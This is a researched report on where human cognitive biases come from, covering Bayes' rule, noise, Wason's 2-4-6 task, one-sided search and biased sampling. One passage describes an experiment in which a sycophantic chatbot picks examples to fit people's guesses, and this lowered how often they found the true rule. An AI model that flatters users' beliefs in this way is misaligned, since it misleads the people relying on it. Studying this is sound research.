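# Where human cognitive biases come from: gathering evidence, weighing it and judging likelihood

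## What a cognitive bias is and how one is measured

The *Encyclopedia of Human Behavior* defines a cognitive bias as a "systematic error in judgment and decision-making common to all human beings" and lists three possible sources: cognitive limits, motives, and adaptation to natural environments. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018) quote this definition in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, where they ask how such errors might mislead people who read the output of machine-learning programs. They note that much of the work on correcting biases has focused on medicine and the courts, apparently because errors there have such serious consequences.

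Cognitive limits are the bounds on attention, memory and computation that all people share. When asked whether homicide or diabetes kills more often, many people wrongly pick homicide, as McKenzie reports in a 2005 chapter of the *Handbook of Cognition*. Few people know the death rates, so they judge by how easily examples come to mind, and murders come to mind easily. Psychologists call this kind of short cut a heuristic, a simple rule of judgement that uses only part of the available information.

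Motives can affect judgement when someone wants a conclusion to be true, whether for comfort, self-regard, gain or loyalty to a group. For example, two rival football supporters watch the same replay of a late tackle. The one whose team made the tackle sees a fair challenge, while the other sees a foul.

Adaptation covers habits of judgement that suit one environment, or one balance of harm between possible errors, and fail in another. For example, a walker on a dim path leaps back from a stick that looks like a snake. In snake country the habit is useful because a needless leap wastes only a second, while missing a snake may be fatal. In a city park the habit produces only false alarms.

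The encyclopedia's phrase "common to all human beings" is too strong if it means that everybody makes the error. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, point to the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate two events together as more probable than one of them alone. Some participants in those experiments typically answer correctly. It is also odd to call the walker's leap an error at all. Researchers disagree about whether biases are errors. Kliegr and colleagues report that the psychologist Pohl sorts their views into three groups, which treat biases as malfunctions, as faulty by-products of processes that otherwise work, or as adaptive responses. Most researchers hold the by-product view. Haselton and Nettle, who take the adaptive view, describe the mind as built for "fitness maximization, not truth preservation".

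A habit can therefore help people survive and still lead them to false beliefs, so the word "bias" means little unless the standard is stated. In this report, a bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from a stated standard of correct reasoning or from the truth.

### Where errors enter

Someone who reasons from evidence has to gather it, weigh it and then judge how likely the conclusion is. A buyer looking at a second-hand car gathers evidence when she questions the seller and listens to the engine. She weighs it when she decides how much a rattle should count against a clean service record. She judges likelihood when she concludes that the car has a nine in ten chance of lasting the year. If she ends up too confident, the fault could lie in any of the three steps. She may have questioned only the seller, given the rattle too little weight, or weighed everything sensibly and then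 overestimated the car's chances.

Hahn and Harris similarly separate the accumulation of evidence from the internal estimate a person forms from it, but they also separate that estimate from the one the person reports, which may differ. They argue that bad weighing produces a consistent error more reliably than selective gathering does. A buyer who chooses whom to ask can't control the answers, and even the seller may mention the gearbox, whereas a buyer who discounts every unwelcome fact will err in the same direction each time. When only the gathering is at fault, the result is what Bar-Hillel and Budescu called "an unbiased evaluation of a biased body of evidence".

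### Bayes' rule and a worked case

For weighing evidence the usual standard is Bayes' rule, which fixes how far a belief should move when new evidence arrives. It starts from the base rate, or prior: how likely the hypothesis is before anyone considers the new evidence. It ends with the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in. With H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

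P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not-H) × P(E | not-H)]

The same rule is easier to use in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio, P(E | H) ÷ P(E | not-H), is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

*How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) works through a medical problem adapted from the health-policy researcher David Eddy. Among forty-year-old women who attend routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. A mammogram comes back positive for 80% of the women with the disease and 9.6% of those without it. The task is to estimate how likely it is that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

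True positives make up 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008 of all the women screened, and false alarms make up 0.99 × 0.096 = 0.095. The posterior is 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.095), or about 7.8%.

The woman's odds of having cancer are 1 to 99 before the test. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.096, or about 8.3, so a positive result multiplies those odds by about 8.3, raising them to about 1 to 12. The test is fairly informative, but the initial odds are very low. If half the women in the group had cancer, the same result would mean an 89% probability of cancer.

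Eddy reported that about 95 out of 100 physicians put the figure between 70% and 80%. This is overinference, which means changing a belief more than the evidence warrants (underinference means changing it less). The physicians' answers are close to the 80% detection rate, which suggests that many of them instead estimated how often women with cancer test positive.

People who agree on a rule can still disagree about what to put into it. McKenzie illustrates this with Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a hit-and-run accident involving a cab. In the city, 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and the court finds that the witness names either colour correctly 80% of the time. Bayes' rule gives a 41% chance that the cab was Blue. The median participant said 80%, apparently ignoring the base rate.

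Birnbaum objected in 1983 that the calculation assumes the witness behaves the same way in the street as in the court's test, where the two colours were equally common. A witness who knows that most cabs are Green might want better evidence before calling one Blue. If the witness sets the standard of evidence so as to be right as often as possible, the probability that the cab was Blue comes out at 82%. The participants' answer, a gross error under the original assumptions, is then nearly perfect. Nothing shows that participants reasoned as Birnbaum did, but an experimenter who calls their answer biased has to defend the assumptions as well as the arithmetic.

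### Bias, noise and ignorance

Suppose a house is worth 300,000. Three valuers from one firm all price it at 310,000, and three from another firm price it at 280,000, 300,000 and 320,000. The first firm has a bias of 10,000 and no scatter. The second has no bias because its errors cancel out, but a customer who gets only one valuation could still get one that is wrong by 20,000. Scatter between judgements of the same case, with no constant direction, is called noise.

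Statisticians combine the two in one equation:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias here is the average judgement minus the truth, and variance is the average squared distance of the judgements from their own average. Mean squared error is the bias squared plus the variance. With judgements measured in thousands, it is 10² + 0 = 100 for the first firm and 0 + 267 = 267 for the second, so the biased firm is more accurate by this measure.

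Noise is easy to overlook because no single judgement reveals it. Daniel Kahneman spent most of his career studying bias before he co-wrote the book *Noise*. Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* cites the book's example of an insurance company whose executives expected its underwriters to differ by about 10% when judging the same case. The underwriters actually differed by around 55%. Kahneman suspects that noise does more damage than bias in many situations.

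Doctors' answers to the same question can show both a common response and wide variation. Gigerenzer's *Helping Physicians Understand Screening Tests Will Improve Health Care* reports that when he and Hoffrage put a mammogram question to German doctors, the most common answer was 90%, but the answers ranged from 1% to 90%. He calls Eddy's earlier study informal, and the close agreement among its answers may understate how much physicians vary.

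Ignorance is a separate problem from bias. A doctor who has never learned how rare a cancer is will misread a positive test, and supplying the figure should correct the mistake. Eddy's physicians already had every figure they needed, but they may not have known Bayes' rule. The philosopher L. J. Cohen argued in 1981 that many supposed demonstrations of irrationality show only that participants were never taught probability theory, or that the experimenter applied the wrong norm. According to McKenzie, most psychologists were unpersuaded. Cohen had a point that a wrong answer may not prove irrationality, but not knowing a formula does not by itself explain why people err in the same direction. If 95 physicians in 100 give an answer near 75%, they are doing something in place of Bayes' rule, and a theory of bias has to identify what it is.

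Hahn and Harris set three conditions for calling a way of judging harmfully biased. It must be wrong on average, be wrong across a broad range of cases, and do harm, first of all by making judgments less accurate. They think most research on bias fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

Experimenters need to test a range of cases to identify a bias correctly. A doctor who ignores base rates and assumes that every patient has a 50% chance of being ill before the mammogram will put the chance at 89% after any positive result. In a group where 1% of patients are ill, the right answer is 7.8%, so the doctor seems to overestimate the risk, but in a group where 90% are ill, the right answer is 98.7%, and the same doctor seems to underestimate it. An experimenter who tested only one of these groups would mistake the doctor's neglect of base rates for a general tendency to overestimate or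 underestimate risk.

The condition about cost is needed because some biases improve accuracy. Hahn and Harris give the example of estimating how common a disease is from a small sample. The obvious estimate, the proportion of ill people in the sample, is unbiased. A Bayesian who starts out treating every possible proportion as equally likely instead adds one to the number of ill people and two to the sample size before dividing. If nobody in a sample of five is ill, this gives one in seven instead of zero. This method is biased because it pulls estimates towards a half, but its estimates vary less from sample to sample. For samples of five, its mean squared error, averaged over all possible true proportions, is 0.024, against 0.033 for the unbiased method.

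### Coherence and accuracy

Bayes' rule is one of the standards that psychologists group under coherence, meaning that a person's beliefs should fit together according to logic and the rules of probability. Accuracy, which many psychologists call correspondence, means being right about the world. A judgement can meet either standard and fail the other.

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, show that coherent beliefs can be much further from the truth than incoherent ones. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1% chance that it does, is coherent because the two figures add up to 100%. The South African government under Mbeki held a similar belief and delayed a treatment programme, which led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. Someone who is 99.9% sure that HIV does cause AIDS, and gives a 1% chance that it does not, is much closer to the truth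 but incoherent, because the two figures add up to more than 100%.

There is also a good argument for coherence, which Hahn and Harris take from the mathematician de Finetti. If each probability p is given a penalty of (1 − p)² when the event turns out true and p² when it turns out false, then for any incoherent set of beliefs there is a coherent set with a lower total penalty whatever the facts are. In the HIV case, moving from 99.9% and 1% to 99.45% and 0.55% lowers the total penalty whether or not HIV causes AIDS. But the gain is tiny, and coherent beliefs can still be disastrously wrong. Given that HIV does cause AIDS, the move lowers the penalty from 0.00010 to 0.00006, while the coherent denier's penalty is 1.96.

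There is little evidence on how much incoherence harms people in practice. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, surveyed economists about a screening test for prostate cancer. Those whose beliefs about the test were consistent had, if anything, less accurate beliefs about the risk of the disease. Arkes and colleagues searched 1,036 articles on preference reversals, in which people prefer one option when choosing and the other when pricing. Only four tested whether the inconsistency left people worse off, and in those four people soon made fewer reversals or lost less by them. This undermines any confident claim that incoherence is ruinous, though it could still do harm that hardly anyone has looked for.

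### How the field developed

In the 1950s the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed the idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people decide with limited time, knowledge and computing power, and so look for an option that is good enough. He later compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of scissors, because neither explains behaviour alone. In the 1960s Ward Edwards and others compared people's judgements with Bayes' rule, often using coloured chips drawn from bags. They found that people revised their estimates in the right direction but by too little, which Edwards called conservatism. In "Man as an intuitive statistician" (1967), Peterson and Beach reviewed 110 articles and judged statistical theory a good first approximation to the way people draw inferences.

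Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reversed this verdict within a few years. They wrote in 1972 that people are "not Bayesian at all". They proposed that people judge probability by heuristics such as ease of recall or resemblance to a stereotype, and they designed problems on which the heuristic and the rules of probability give different answers. Such problems are useful for revealing how people reason, but they are poor for estimating how often that reasoning causes errors. Tversky and Kahneman described heuristics as usually effective, but their 1974 article illustrated only the failures, as Lopes complained. They later conceded that "the method has become a significant part of the message".

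Gerd Gigerenzer has been their most persistent critic, and he writes openly as a participant in the dispute in *The rationality wars* (2024). He objects that they treated logic and probability theory as a universal norm and blamed the mind for every mismatch, even though a simple rule that fails on a written puzzle may work well in the environment where people use it. He adds that the studies of the 1960s, which reached favorable conclusions about human reasoning, used real random devices, while those of the 1970s, which reached unfavorable ones, used hypothetical text problems. Hahn and Harris think the two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. Both hold that heuristics often succeed and also fail in predictable ways, but they differ over which to emphasize.

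### One error, several causes

The encyclopedia rightly joins its three sources of bias with "and/or", because they can act together. The physicians' 75% could come from a limit on computation, since few people can combine three percentages in their heads. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage attribute it to a mismatch with the format, arguing that minds adapted to counting cases do better when the same figures appear as counts. Motive could also play a part, since a doctor who dreads missing a tumour has some reason to prefer the higher number. All three explanations could apply to one doctor, and the size of the error does not show which do. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change one thing at a time, such as the arithmetic required, the form of the figures or the doctor's stake in the answer, and see whether the error changes.

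## How people choose which evidence to look for

Someone who keeps getting headaches wonders whether coffee is the cause. She types "coffee causes headaches" into a search engine, reads the first few results and gives up coffee. She could have gone wrong at any step. She thought of only one possible cause, worded her search as if she knew the answer, consulted one source and stopped early.

People tend to seek evidence that fits what they already believe. Many psychologists call this confirmation bias, but they also use the name for interpreting evidence in a belief's favour and for remembering the favourable parts best. This section covers only how people seek evidence. Psychologists have argued for decades about how bad a habit this is, and much of the argument goes back to one small experiment with numbers.

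### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, each student wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and learned whether each set fitted. Students were to announce a rule only when highly confident of it. The rule was that the numbers increase.

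Six students announced the right rule at their first attempt. Twenty-two announced a wrong one, most often that the numbers go up in twos, and one student never announced a rule. The six tried an average of 8.0 triples before announcing a rule, compared with 3.68 for the 22. Wason also calculated the ratio of triples that clashed with the reasons a student gave to triples that fitted them. This ratio averaged 1.79 among the six and 0.24 among the 22. Fifteen of the 22 tried no clashing triples.

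A student who suspects that the numbers go up in twos might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" both times. Every triple that goes up in twos also increases, so she will keep hearing "yes" as long as she tests only such triples. To discover her mistake, she has to try a triple that breaks her rule, such as 2, 4, 7, and hear "yes" again.

Some students held on to a rule after learning that it was wrong. In more than half of the cases where a rule was rejected, the student's next triple still fitted it. One student announced that the middle number is the average of the other two and, after that was rejected, that neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount, which is almost the same rule in other words. Wason compared this to magical thinking, where a believer blames a failed spell on its pronunciation. But of the 13 students who announced exactly one wrong rule, ten got it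 right on their next attempt, so being told "no" was enough to change how most of them searched.

The task also encouraged mistakes. Wason asked the students to use as few triples as possible, which gave them a reason to stop early, and he chose a rule so broad that nearly every obvious guess was too narrow. He acknowledged that students used to number puzzles might have assumed that only one rule could fit 2, 4, 6.

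### When testing for "yes" works

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that psychologists had run together two different habits. Wason's students used a positive test strategy, which means testing cases where one's hypothesis predicts "yes". That is different from avoiding tests that could prove one wrong. Whether a positive test can refute a hypothesis depends on how the cases it covers overlap with the cases that really have the property. Klayman and Ha's examples all start from the guess that the numbers go up in twos:

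| True rule | The guess is | Can a triple that fits the guess refute it? | Can a triple that breaks the guess refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | too narrow | No | Yes: 2, 4, 7 gets "yes" |
| Three even numbers | partly right | Yes: 1, 3, 5 gets "no" | Yes: 4, 6, 2 gets "yes" |
| Consecutive even numbers | too broad | Yes: 1, 3, 5 gets "no" | No |

Wason's task belongs in the top row. In ordinary life people seldom know which row they are in, but they may know roughly how common the property is. Klayman and Ha show that this is enough to choose a test if the hypothesis is about the right size, meaning that it picks out about as many cases as really have the property. If t is the share of all cases that have the property, then

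chance that a positive test refutes = chance that a negative test refutes × (1 − t) ÷ t

A positive test examines a case where the hypothesis predicts that some property is present. When fewer than half of all cases have the property, and the hypothesis predicts it in as many cases as have it, positive tests refute a flawed hypothesis more often than negative tests do. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 10,000 have a disease, and a doctor's hypothesis about its cause picks out a risk group of 100 people, of whom 40 are ill. The hypothesis is wrong about 60 healthy people inside the group and 60 ill people outside it. The doctor has a 60% chance of finding a mistake by examining someone in the risk group, and about a 0.6% chance by examining someone from the other 9,900.

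Klayman and Ha argue that most of the things people try to predict are rare in this sense, and that people put little trust in a hypothesis that obviously covers too many or too few cases. The first claim is plausible, but the second is weaker, because a guess that starts from one striking example tends to copy that example's details, as "goes up in twos" does. Wason's property was fairly rare, since only about a sixth of all triples increase, but the students' guesses covered far fewer. Klayman and Ha think people test for "yes" by default, rather than by working any of this out, because it usually serves them well. On this view, the habit is an adaptation that fails in an unusual environment.

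Counting confirming and clashing tests therefore can't show by itself that someone is avoiding the truth. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which gives the task to language models, acknowledges this objection but, like similar work, still uses Wason's ratio to measure confirmation bias.

A recent version of the task suggests that seeking a counterexample may not help much either. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 people guess a rule, which was that all three numbers are even, from examples supplied by a chatbot. Everyone saw 2, 4, 6 and then two more triples, and stated a guess after each. When the chatbot chose triples to fit the person's guess, 8.4% found the rule. When it chose triples to break the guess, 14.1% did, a difference that could easily be chance. When the triples came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% found it.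 The reason may be that a counterexample to one guess can still fit similar guesses. For example, 2, 8, 14 rules out "goes up by two" but fits "increasing even numbers", while a random list soon includes a triple that goes down. More people dropped out of the random group than any other before the final confidence rating, so its lead may be somewhat too large.

### What people type into a search box

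Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, tested in 21 studies with 9,906 people whether beliefs affect search terms and whether search terms then affect beliefs. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs about six topics, including caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, and wrote a search term for each. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. Most terms were neutral, and the share that leaned one way ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus. People's terms tended to lean towards their beliefs, but the correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.24.

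The correlation was higher, at 0.34, when 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had written their search term to confirm what they believed, and without those people the correlation was still 0.31. In three later studies, between 5% and 11% of people gave this reason. People don't always notice their motives or want to mention them, but these answers make deliberate confirmation an unlikely explanation for most of the effect.

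Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned search terms to test how they affect beliefs. Across six studies, 1,658 people searched Google for one side of a topic, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs differed in the direction of the assigned term on every topic, by between 0.29 standard deviations (crime rates) and 1.39 (nuclear energy). When 251 people saw identical results under different caffeine search terms, their beliefs did not differ, so the wording of the term alone did not cause the effect.

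ChatGPT's answers had a similar effect on 774 people, although they also mentioned the opposing view. The groups differed by about half a standard deviation on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy. The paper gives 0.1 for caffeine, but this is probably a misprint because it is too small to fit the significance level reported beside it. What people searched for could also affect their behaviour. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who had to search for the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had to search for its risks.

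These experiments show how a one-sided search can affect people who have to make one, but they overstate its effect in ordinary use, where most search terms are neutral. A study closer to ordinary use asked 751 people for their beliefs about caffeine before and after a Google search. When people used their own terms, each extra point of prior belief went with 0.64 of a point of later belief. When everyone used the term "caffeine health benefits and risks", the figure fell to 0.55. The slant of people's own terms accounted for only about 0.045 of the 0.64, so most of the persistence in belief had other causes. Some of it is reasonable under Bayes' rule, since one page of search results shouldn't erase everything a person knew before.

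Leung and Urminsky then looked for remedies. Having people search a second time had no measurable effect in a study of 130 people. When people were asked before searching to imagine how the opposite term might have changed their beliefs, the gap in beliefs between those assigned each term roughly halved, from 1.67 points to 0.87 on a seven-point scale. They also tested broader results. A custom search engine secretly alternated the usual results with results for a balanced term, and a custom chatbot gave 793 people either the most relevant answer or one that covered several perspectives. Both broader versions shifted the average belief by about half a point, and people rated them just as useful and relevant.

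Leung and Urminsky conclude that changing the search algorithm works better than prompting the user. This is plausible because broader results don't require users to make an effort or suspect their own bias, but the two remedies were never tested side by side. They also measured whether beliefs changed, but not whether the new beliefs were more accurate. Balanced results are probably an improvement for a topic like the health effects of caffeine, but they point out that broader results on a question like where Barack Obama was born could introduce some users to misinformation.

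### Why people search this way

People may find it hard to keep more than one hypothesis in mind. The best evidence comes from a 1980 experiment, described by Klayman and Ha, in which Tweney and colleagues made a small change to Wason's task. They labelled increasing triples DAX and all others MED, instead of "yes" and "no". Participants ran even fewer negative tests than usual, but they succeeded far more often. They treated DAX and MED as two rules and looked for examples of each, and an example of MED is a negative test of DAX. The logic of the task and the participants' stake in it were unchanged, so the difficulty seems to lie in thinking of an alternative worth testing.

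The same limit would affect the search for a likelihood ratio. The woman with headaches needs to know how often she gets them on days with coffee and on days without. If coffee is the only cause she has in mind, she will probably check only the days with coffee. People tend to choose well when a task sets out both kinds of evidence, but do worse when they have to think of the missing kind themselves.

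Motives can affect a search too. Selective exposure means choosing information because it agrees with one's beliefs or feels better to read. Information avoidance means not looking at all, as when a patient leaves a letter from the hospital unopened. Hart and colleagues found in a meta-analysis of selective exposure experiments that people generally prefer agreeable information. The preference is harder to establish outside the laboratory. *Understanding dynamics of polarization via multiagent social simulation* summarises the dispute, in which Freedman and Sears argued that people's jobs, education and friends bring them agreeable information without their choosing it. Other researchers have found that people seek opposing information in some situations.

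The wish for comfort may even work against the wish to be right. *When freedom of choice leads to bias* tentatively concludes that people who faced a suggested threat to their health preferred reassuring information, possibly even when it contradicted their own opinion. If this holds up, frightened patients favour good news in their search for information, which looks like confirmation bias only when they already expected good news.

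A more primitive cause might be the attraction of reward. Animals learn to approach things more easily than to avoid them for the same reward. In *Approach-Induced Biases in Human Information Sampling*, Hunt, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) tested whether a similar bias affects where people look, using data from 32,445 people who played a card game on their phones. Each round had two rows of two cards, all face down. After seeing one card, a player could spend points to see more or bet on a row, winning 60 points for the right row and losing 50 for the wrong one. In some rounds the row with the bigger total or product won, and in others the row with the smaller one did.

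The most useful card to turn over is the same whether the row with the bigger product or the smaller product wins. Suppose a player has seen a 9 in one row and a 2 in the other. The first row's product could be from 9 to 90, and the second's only from 2 to 20, so turning over the 9's partner removes more uncertainty. But players tended to turn over the partner of the higher card when the bigger product won, and the partner of the lower card when the smaller product won. When the two cards differed by four or more, changing the winning condition changed the probability of looking in a given row by an average of about 29 percentage points.

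Players showed two other biases, both much smaller. They were about 4 to 8 percentage points more likely to stop and bet when the first card favoured its own row than when it counted against it, and 2 to 3 percentage points less likely to bet on a row they had just declined to look at. They also turned over fewer cards than the best strategy would, but this may not be an error. If they disliked turning over each card as much as losing 5 points in the game, that would explain the average shortfall.

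Hunt and colleagues attribute all three biases to attraction to reward, and people who were more drawn to possible gains in a separate gambling game mostly did show the biases more strongly. But the biases correlated with one another at only 0.06 to 0.21, so a shared cause can't explain much of them. The largest bias can also be explained as a positive test, because the row a player hopes to bet on is the one the player thinks will win.

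People can search for evidence lopsidedly even when they have little at stake. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* (2022), Kaanders, Sepulveda and colleagues showed people two patches of dots and asked which had more. People could then look freely between the patches for a few seconds before choosing again. Comparing the patches requires attention to both, but people looked longer at the one they had chosen, especially if they were confident. This happened in both experiments, which included 28 and 18 people in the analysis. Nobody has a political or emotional stake in dots, so a lopsided search doesn't require a strong motive. A weak motive is harder to rule out, because part of people's pay depended on how well they did and they may dislike having been wrong.

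The longer people looked at their first choice, the less likely they were to change their minds. In one version of the second experiment, Kaanders and colleagues controlled the viewing times, often showing one patch three times as long as the other. The extra time then had no effect on the second choice. They conclude that evidence sways people more when they have sought it themselves.

The looking may also have no influence on the choice. People may look more at the left patch because they already intend to stick with it, which would explain why the link between looking and choice disappeared when the experimenter controlled the viewing. Kaanders and colleagues reject the idea that looking merely expresses confidence, because it predicted confidence in the second choice only in the first experiment. But in their results they report that link in both experiments. The chosen patch also stayed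 highlighted on the screen, which may have drawn people's eyes. The uneven looking did not visibly reduce accuracy, which was about the same whether or not people controlled the viewing.

### Can a confirming search be optimal?

Klayman and Ha defended positive tests as a good rule of thumb. Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026), in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, go further and argue that the best possible search favours sources close to what the searcher already believes. Their searcher has to decide between two hypotheses, for example that energy prices will rise or that they will not, and can consult any of a range of sources, such as newspapers with different slants. Each hypothesis and each source has a position, which is an angle. If hypothesis k is true, a source at angle θ answers "yes" with probability

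cos²(½(θ − θₖ))

where θₖ is the angle of the hypothesis. A source that matches a hypothesis exactly will therefore always answer "yes" if that hypothesis is true. Brody and colleagues calculate which source gives the searcher the lowest chance of ending up with the wrong hypothesis. At even odds it is a neutral one. As the searcher grows surer of a hypothesis, the best source moves towards it.

Someone who is already 95% sure of something can have good reason to consult a source that tends to agree with her. Consulting a neutral source would waste her time, because one answer could hardly change her mind. But if a source would almost certainly say "yes" if she were right, a "no" could change her mind. A good positive test is useful for the same reason, because it can refute the hypothesis.

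If the searcher keeps choosing the best source, starting with probability p for one hypothesis, the chance of a wrong decision after n answers is

½ × [1 − √(1 − 4p(1 − p)cⁿ)]

where c is cos²(δ/2) and δ is the angle between the two hypotheses. This chance shrinks exponentially, and the searcher needs to remember only the latest answer (and how many there have been). Brody and colleagues present both as evolutionary advantages.

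Both advantages look smaller on inspection. Their comparison is with a searcher who has one fixed source and no choice. With the settings they use for that comparison and even starting odds, their formulas give an error of about 2.2% after 200 answers for the best search and about 6% for the fixed source. The error with a fixed source also shrinks exponentially, but more slowly. A searcher who always used a source that exactly matched one hypothesis would be wrong about 4.4% of the time, and at even odds either hypothesis would give the same result. Someone with a fixed source also needs to remember only a running count of the answers.

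The result also depends on strong assumptions. There are only two hypotheses, so the searcher can't miss the truth by failing to think of it, as Wason's students did. Brody and colleagues borrow the probability rules of quantum theory, in which the answers of different sources have no joint probability distribution. Under these rules, reading two newspapers in one order can leave the reader with a different belief from reading them in the opposite order. People's judgements do sometimes depend on order, but that doesn't show that people follow these rules. The sources must also form a continuous range. When Brody and colleagues allow only two newspapers, the one that minimises error is no longer the one that provides the most information. They offer no experiment showing that people choose sources this way.

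The model's assumption most likely to fail in practice is that no source is deceptive. In the model, even a source that exactly matches a hypothesis will sometimes answer "no" when the hypothesis is false, and the searcher knows how often to expect that answer. A newspaper that supports its readers' view whatever happens has a likelihood ratio of one, so someone who reads it every day for a year should be no surer than before.

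## How filtered and repeated information misleads people

A newspaper that supports its readers' views whatever happens can mislead only those who forget how its editors choose stories. Someone who takes the stories as a fair sample of events can weigh each one sensibly and still reach a wrong conclusion, even if they have no opinion to defend and did not choose the source or any search terms.

The psychologist Klaus Fiedler built his sampling approach, a theory of bias, on this point in *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* (2000). Nobody can see a health risk or a defendant's guilt directly, so people infer them from samples of things they can see, such as accident figures or testimony. In *The Theoretical Beauty and Fertility of Sampling Approaches*, Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell divide this process into two stages: the environment supplies a sample,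 then the mind draws a conclusion from it. An experimenter who records the sample can check whether it was already lopsided before anyone drew a conclusion from it.

People think murder is more common than it is. The usual explanation is that murders are easy to recall, but newspapers are also more likely to report a murder than a suicide. Even a reader who remembered every story equally well would overestimate how common murder is if she treated the news as a fair sample.

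Fiedler's second claim is that people pay close attention to data but neglect how the data arose. Fiedler and colleagues describe an experiment by Prager and colleagues in which participants saw random samples of a person's traits and judged how likeable the person was. Their judgements followed the samples closely, grew more extreme as the samples got larger, and gave extra weight to the more informative traits, all of which is consistent with Bayes' rule. But according to Fiedler, people lack the ability to understand and correct for the way a sample came about. In *Metacognitive myopia*, Fiedler argues that they rely on hearsay, advertising and gossip even when the evidence is plainly biased.

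### Small samples

An event with a probability of 0.1 will fail to appear in seven draws 48% of the time, because 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. Suppose people can choose between 3 points for certain and a lottery that gives 32 points with a probability of 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The lottery is worth slightly more on average, at 3.2 points. But nearly half of the people who try it seven times before choosing will never see it win, and they may conclude that it is worthless.

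In well-known experiments on decisions from experience, published by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues in 2004, some participants read the probabilities, while others learned about each lottery only by drawing outcomes from it. People who learn by drawing tend to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are, and their choices differ substantially from those of people who read the odds. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. Fiedler and colleagues think the statistics of small samples can explain many of the findings.

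Those statistics probably can't explain all of them. In seven draws, 52% of people will see the lottery pay at least once, or at least 14% of the time, so they will tend to overrate it. The average observed rate across everyone is exactly 10%. A majority misses the event altogether only with six draws or fewer. If most people who make seven draws still act as if the event hardly ever happens, something else must contribute, such as giving the latest draws too much weight.

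People decide how much to trust a sample, even when it is unrepresentative by chance. After seven losing draws, a Bayesian who started by treating every probability of winning as equally likely would estimate the chance of winning at one in nine instead of zero. That estimate happens to be close to the true chance.

When two things are moderately correlated, most small samples also make the correlation look stronger than it is. Kareev found that this exaggeration is greatest when the sample is about as large as the number of items people can hold in memory at once. He suggested that evolution had limited memory to this size because the exaggeration makes real patterns easier to spot. Fiedler and colleagues admire the idea but note that Juslin and Olsson have criticised it.

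### Stopping after a bad experience

Suppose that half of all visits to a restaurant are good. Every diner whose first visit is bad stays away and goes on believing that the restaurant is always bad. Every diner whose first visit is good returns often enough to learn the true rate. The average final estimate is then

½ × 0 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.25

After the first visit, the average estimate was correct because half of the diners thought the restaurant was always good and half thought it was always bad. Later visits corrected the first group's estimates but not the second's.

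Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. They offered it as an explanation for caution and resistance to change, which people usually attribute to personality or culture.

The effect can occur even when people only sample less after poor early results, rather than stopping completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who samples something twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. The payoffs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner's expected final average is −0.141, and the final average is negative 58.7% of the time.

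This happens because a larger second sample dilutes the first one more. If the first two payoffs average +1, they total 2, and ten more payoffs with an expected value of zero should bring the overall average to about 2 ÷ 12, or 0.17. If the first two average −1, only one more payoff follows, and the overall average should be about −2 ÷ 3, or −0.67. Bad luck therefore lowers the final average more than equally good luck raises it. A learner who sampled more after bad results would become too optimistic instead. Either bias disappears as the samples grow.

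Filtered information can mislead even learners who follow Bayes' rule. Denrell simulated Bayesian learners who knew that what they were sampling was equally likely to have a positive or negative mean. Their beliefs were correct on average, but 53.4% ended up believing the mean was negative, as did 57.7% when the payoffs were noisier. The average was correct because the pessimists had smaller samples and so held less extreme beliefs. A survey that counted these learners' opinions would show a pessimistic majority, although none of them had reasoned badly.

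Some evidence suggests that this also happens outside simulations. Fetchenhauer and Dunning used the effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are: those who expect to be cheated avoid trusting anyone, so they never find out they were wrong. According to the research summary *Hot Stove Effect*, Dittmar and Duchin found that executives who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less. This second finding is weaker evidence because the executives may have learned about a real danger, or cautious firms may have preferred to hire them.

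The effect can also spread through a group. Shoppers avoid products with poor reviews, so those products get few new reviews, and a low rating based on a few unlucky early reviews can persist. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) call this a collective hot stove effect.

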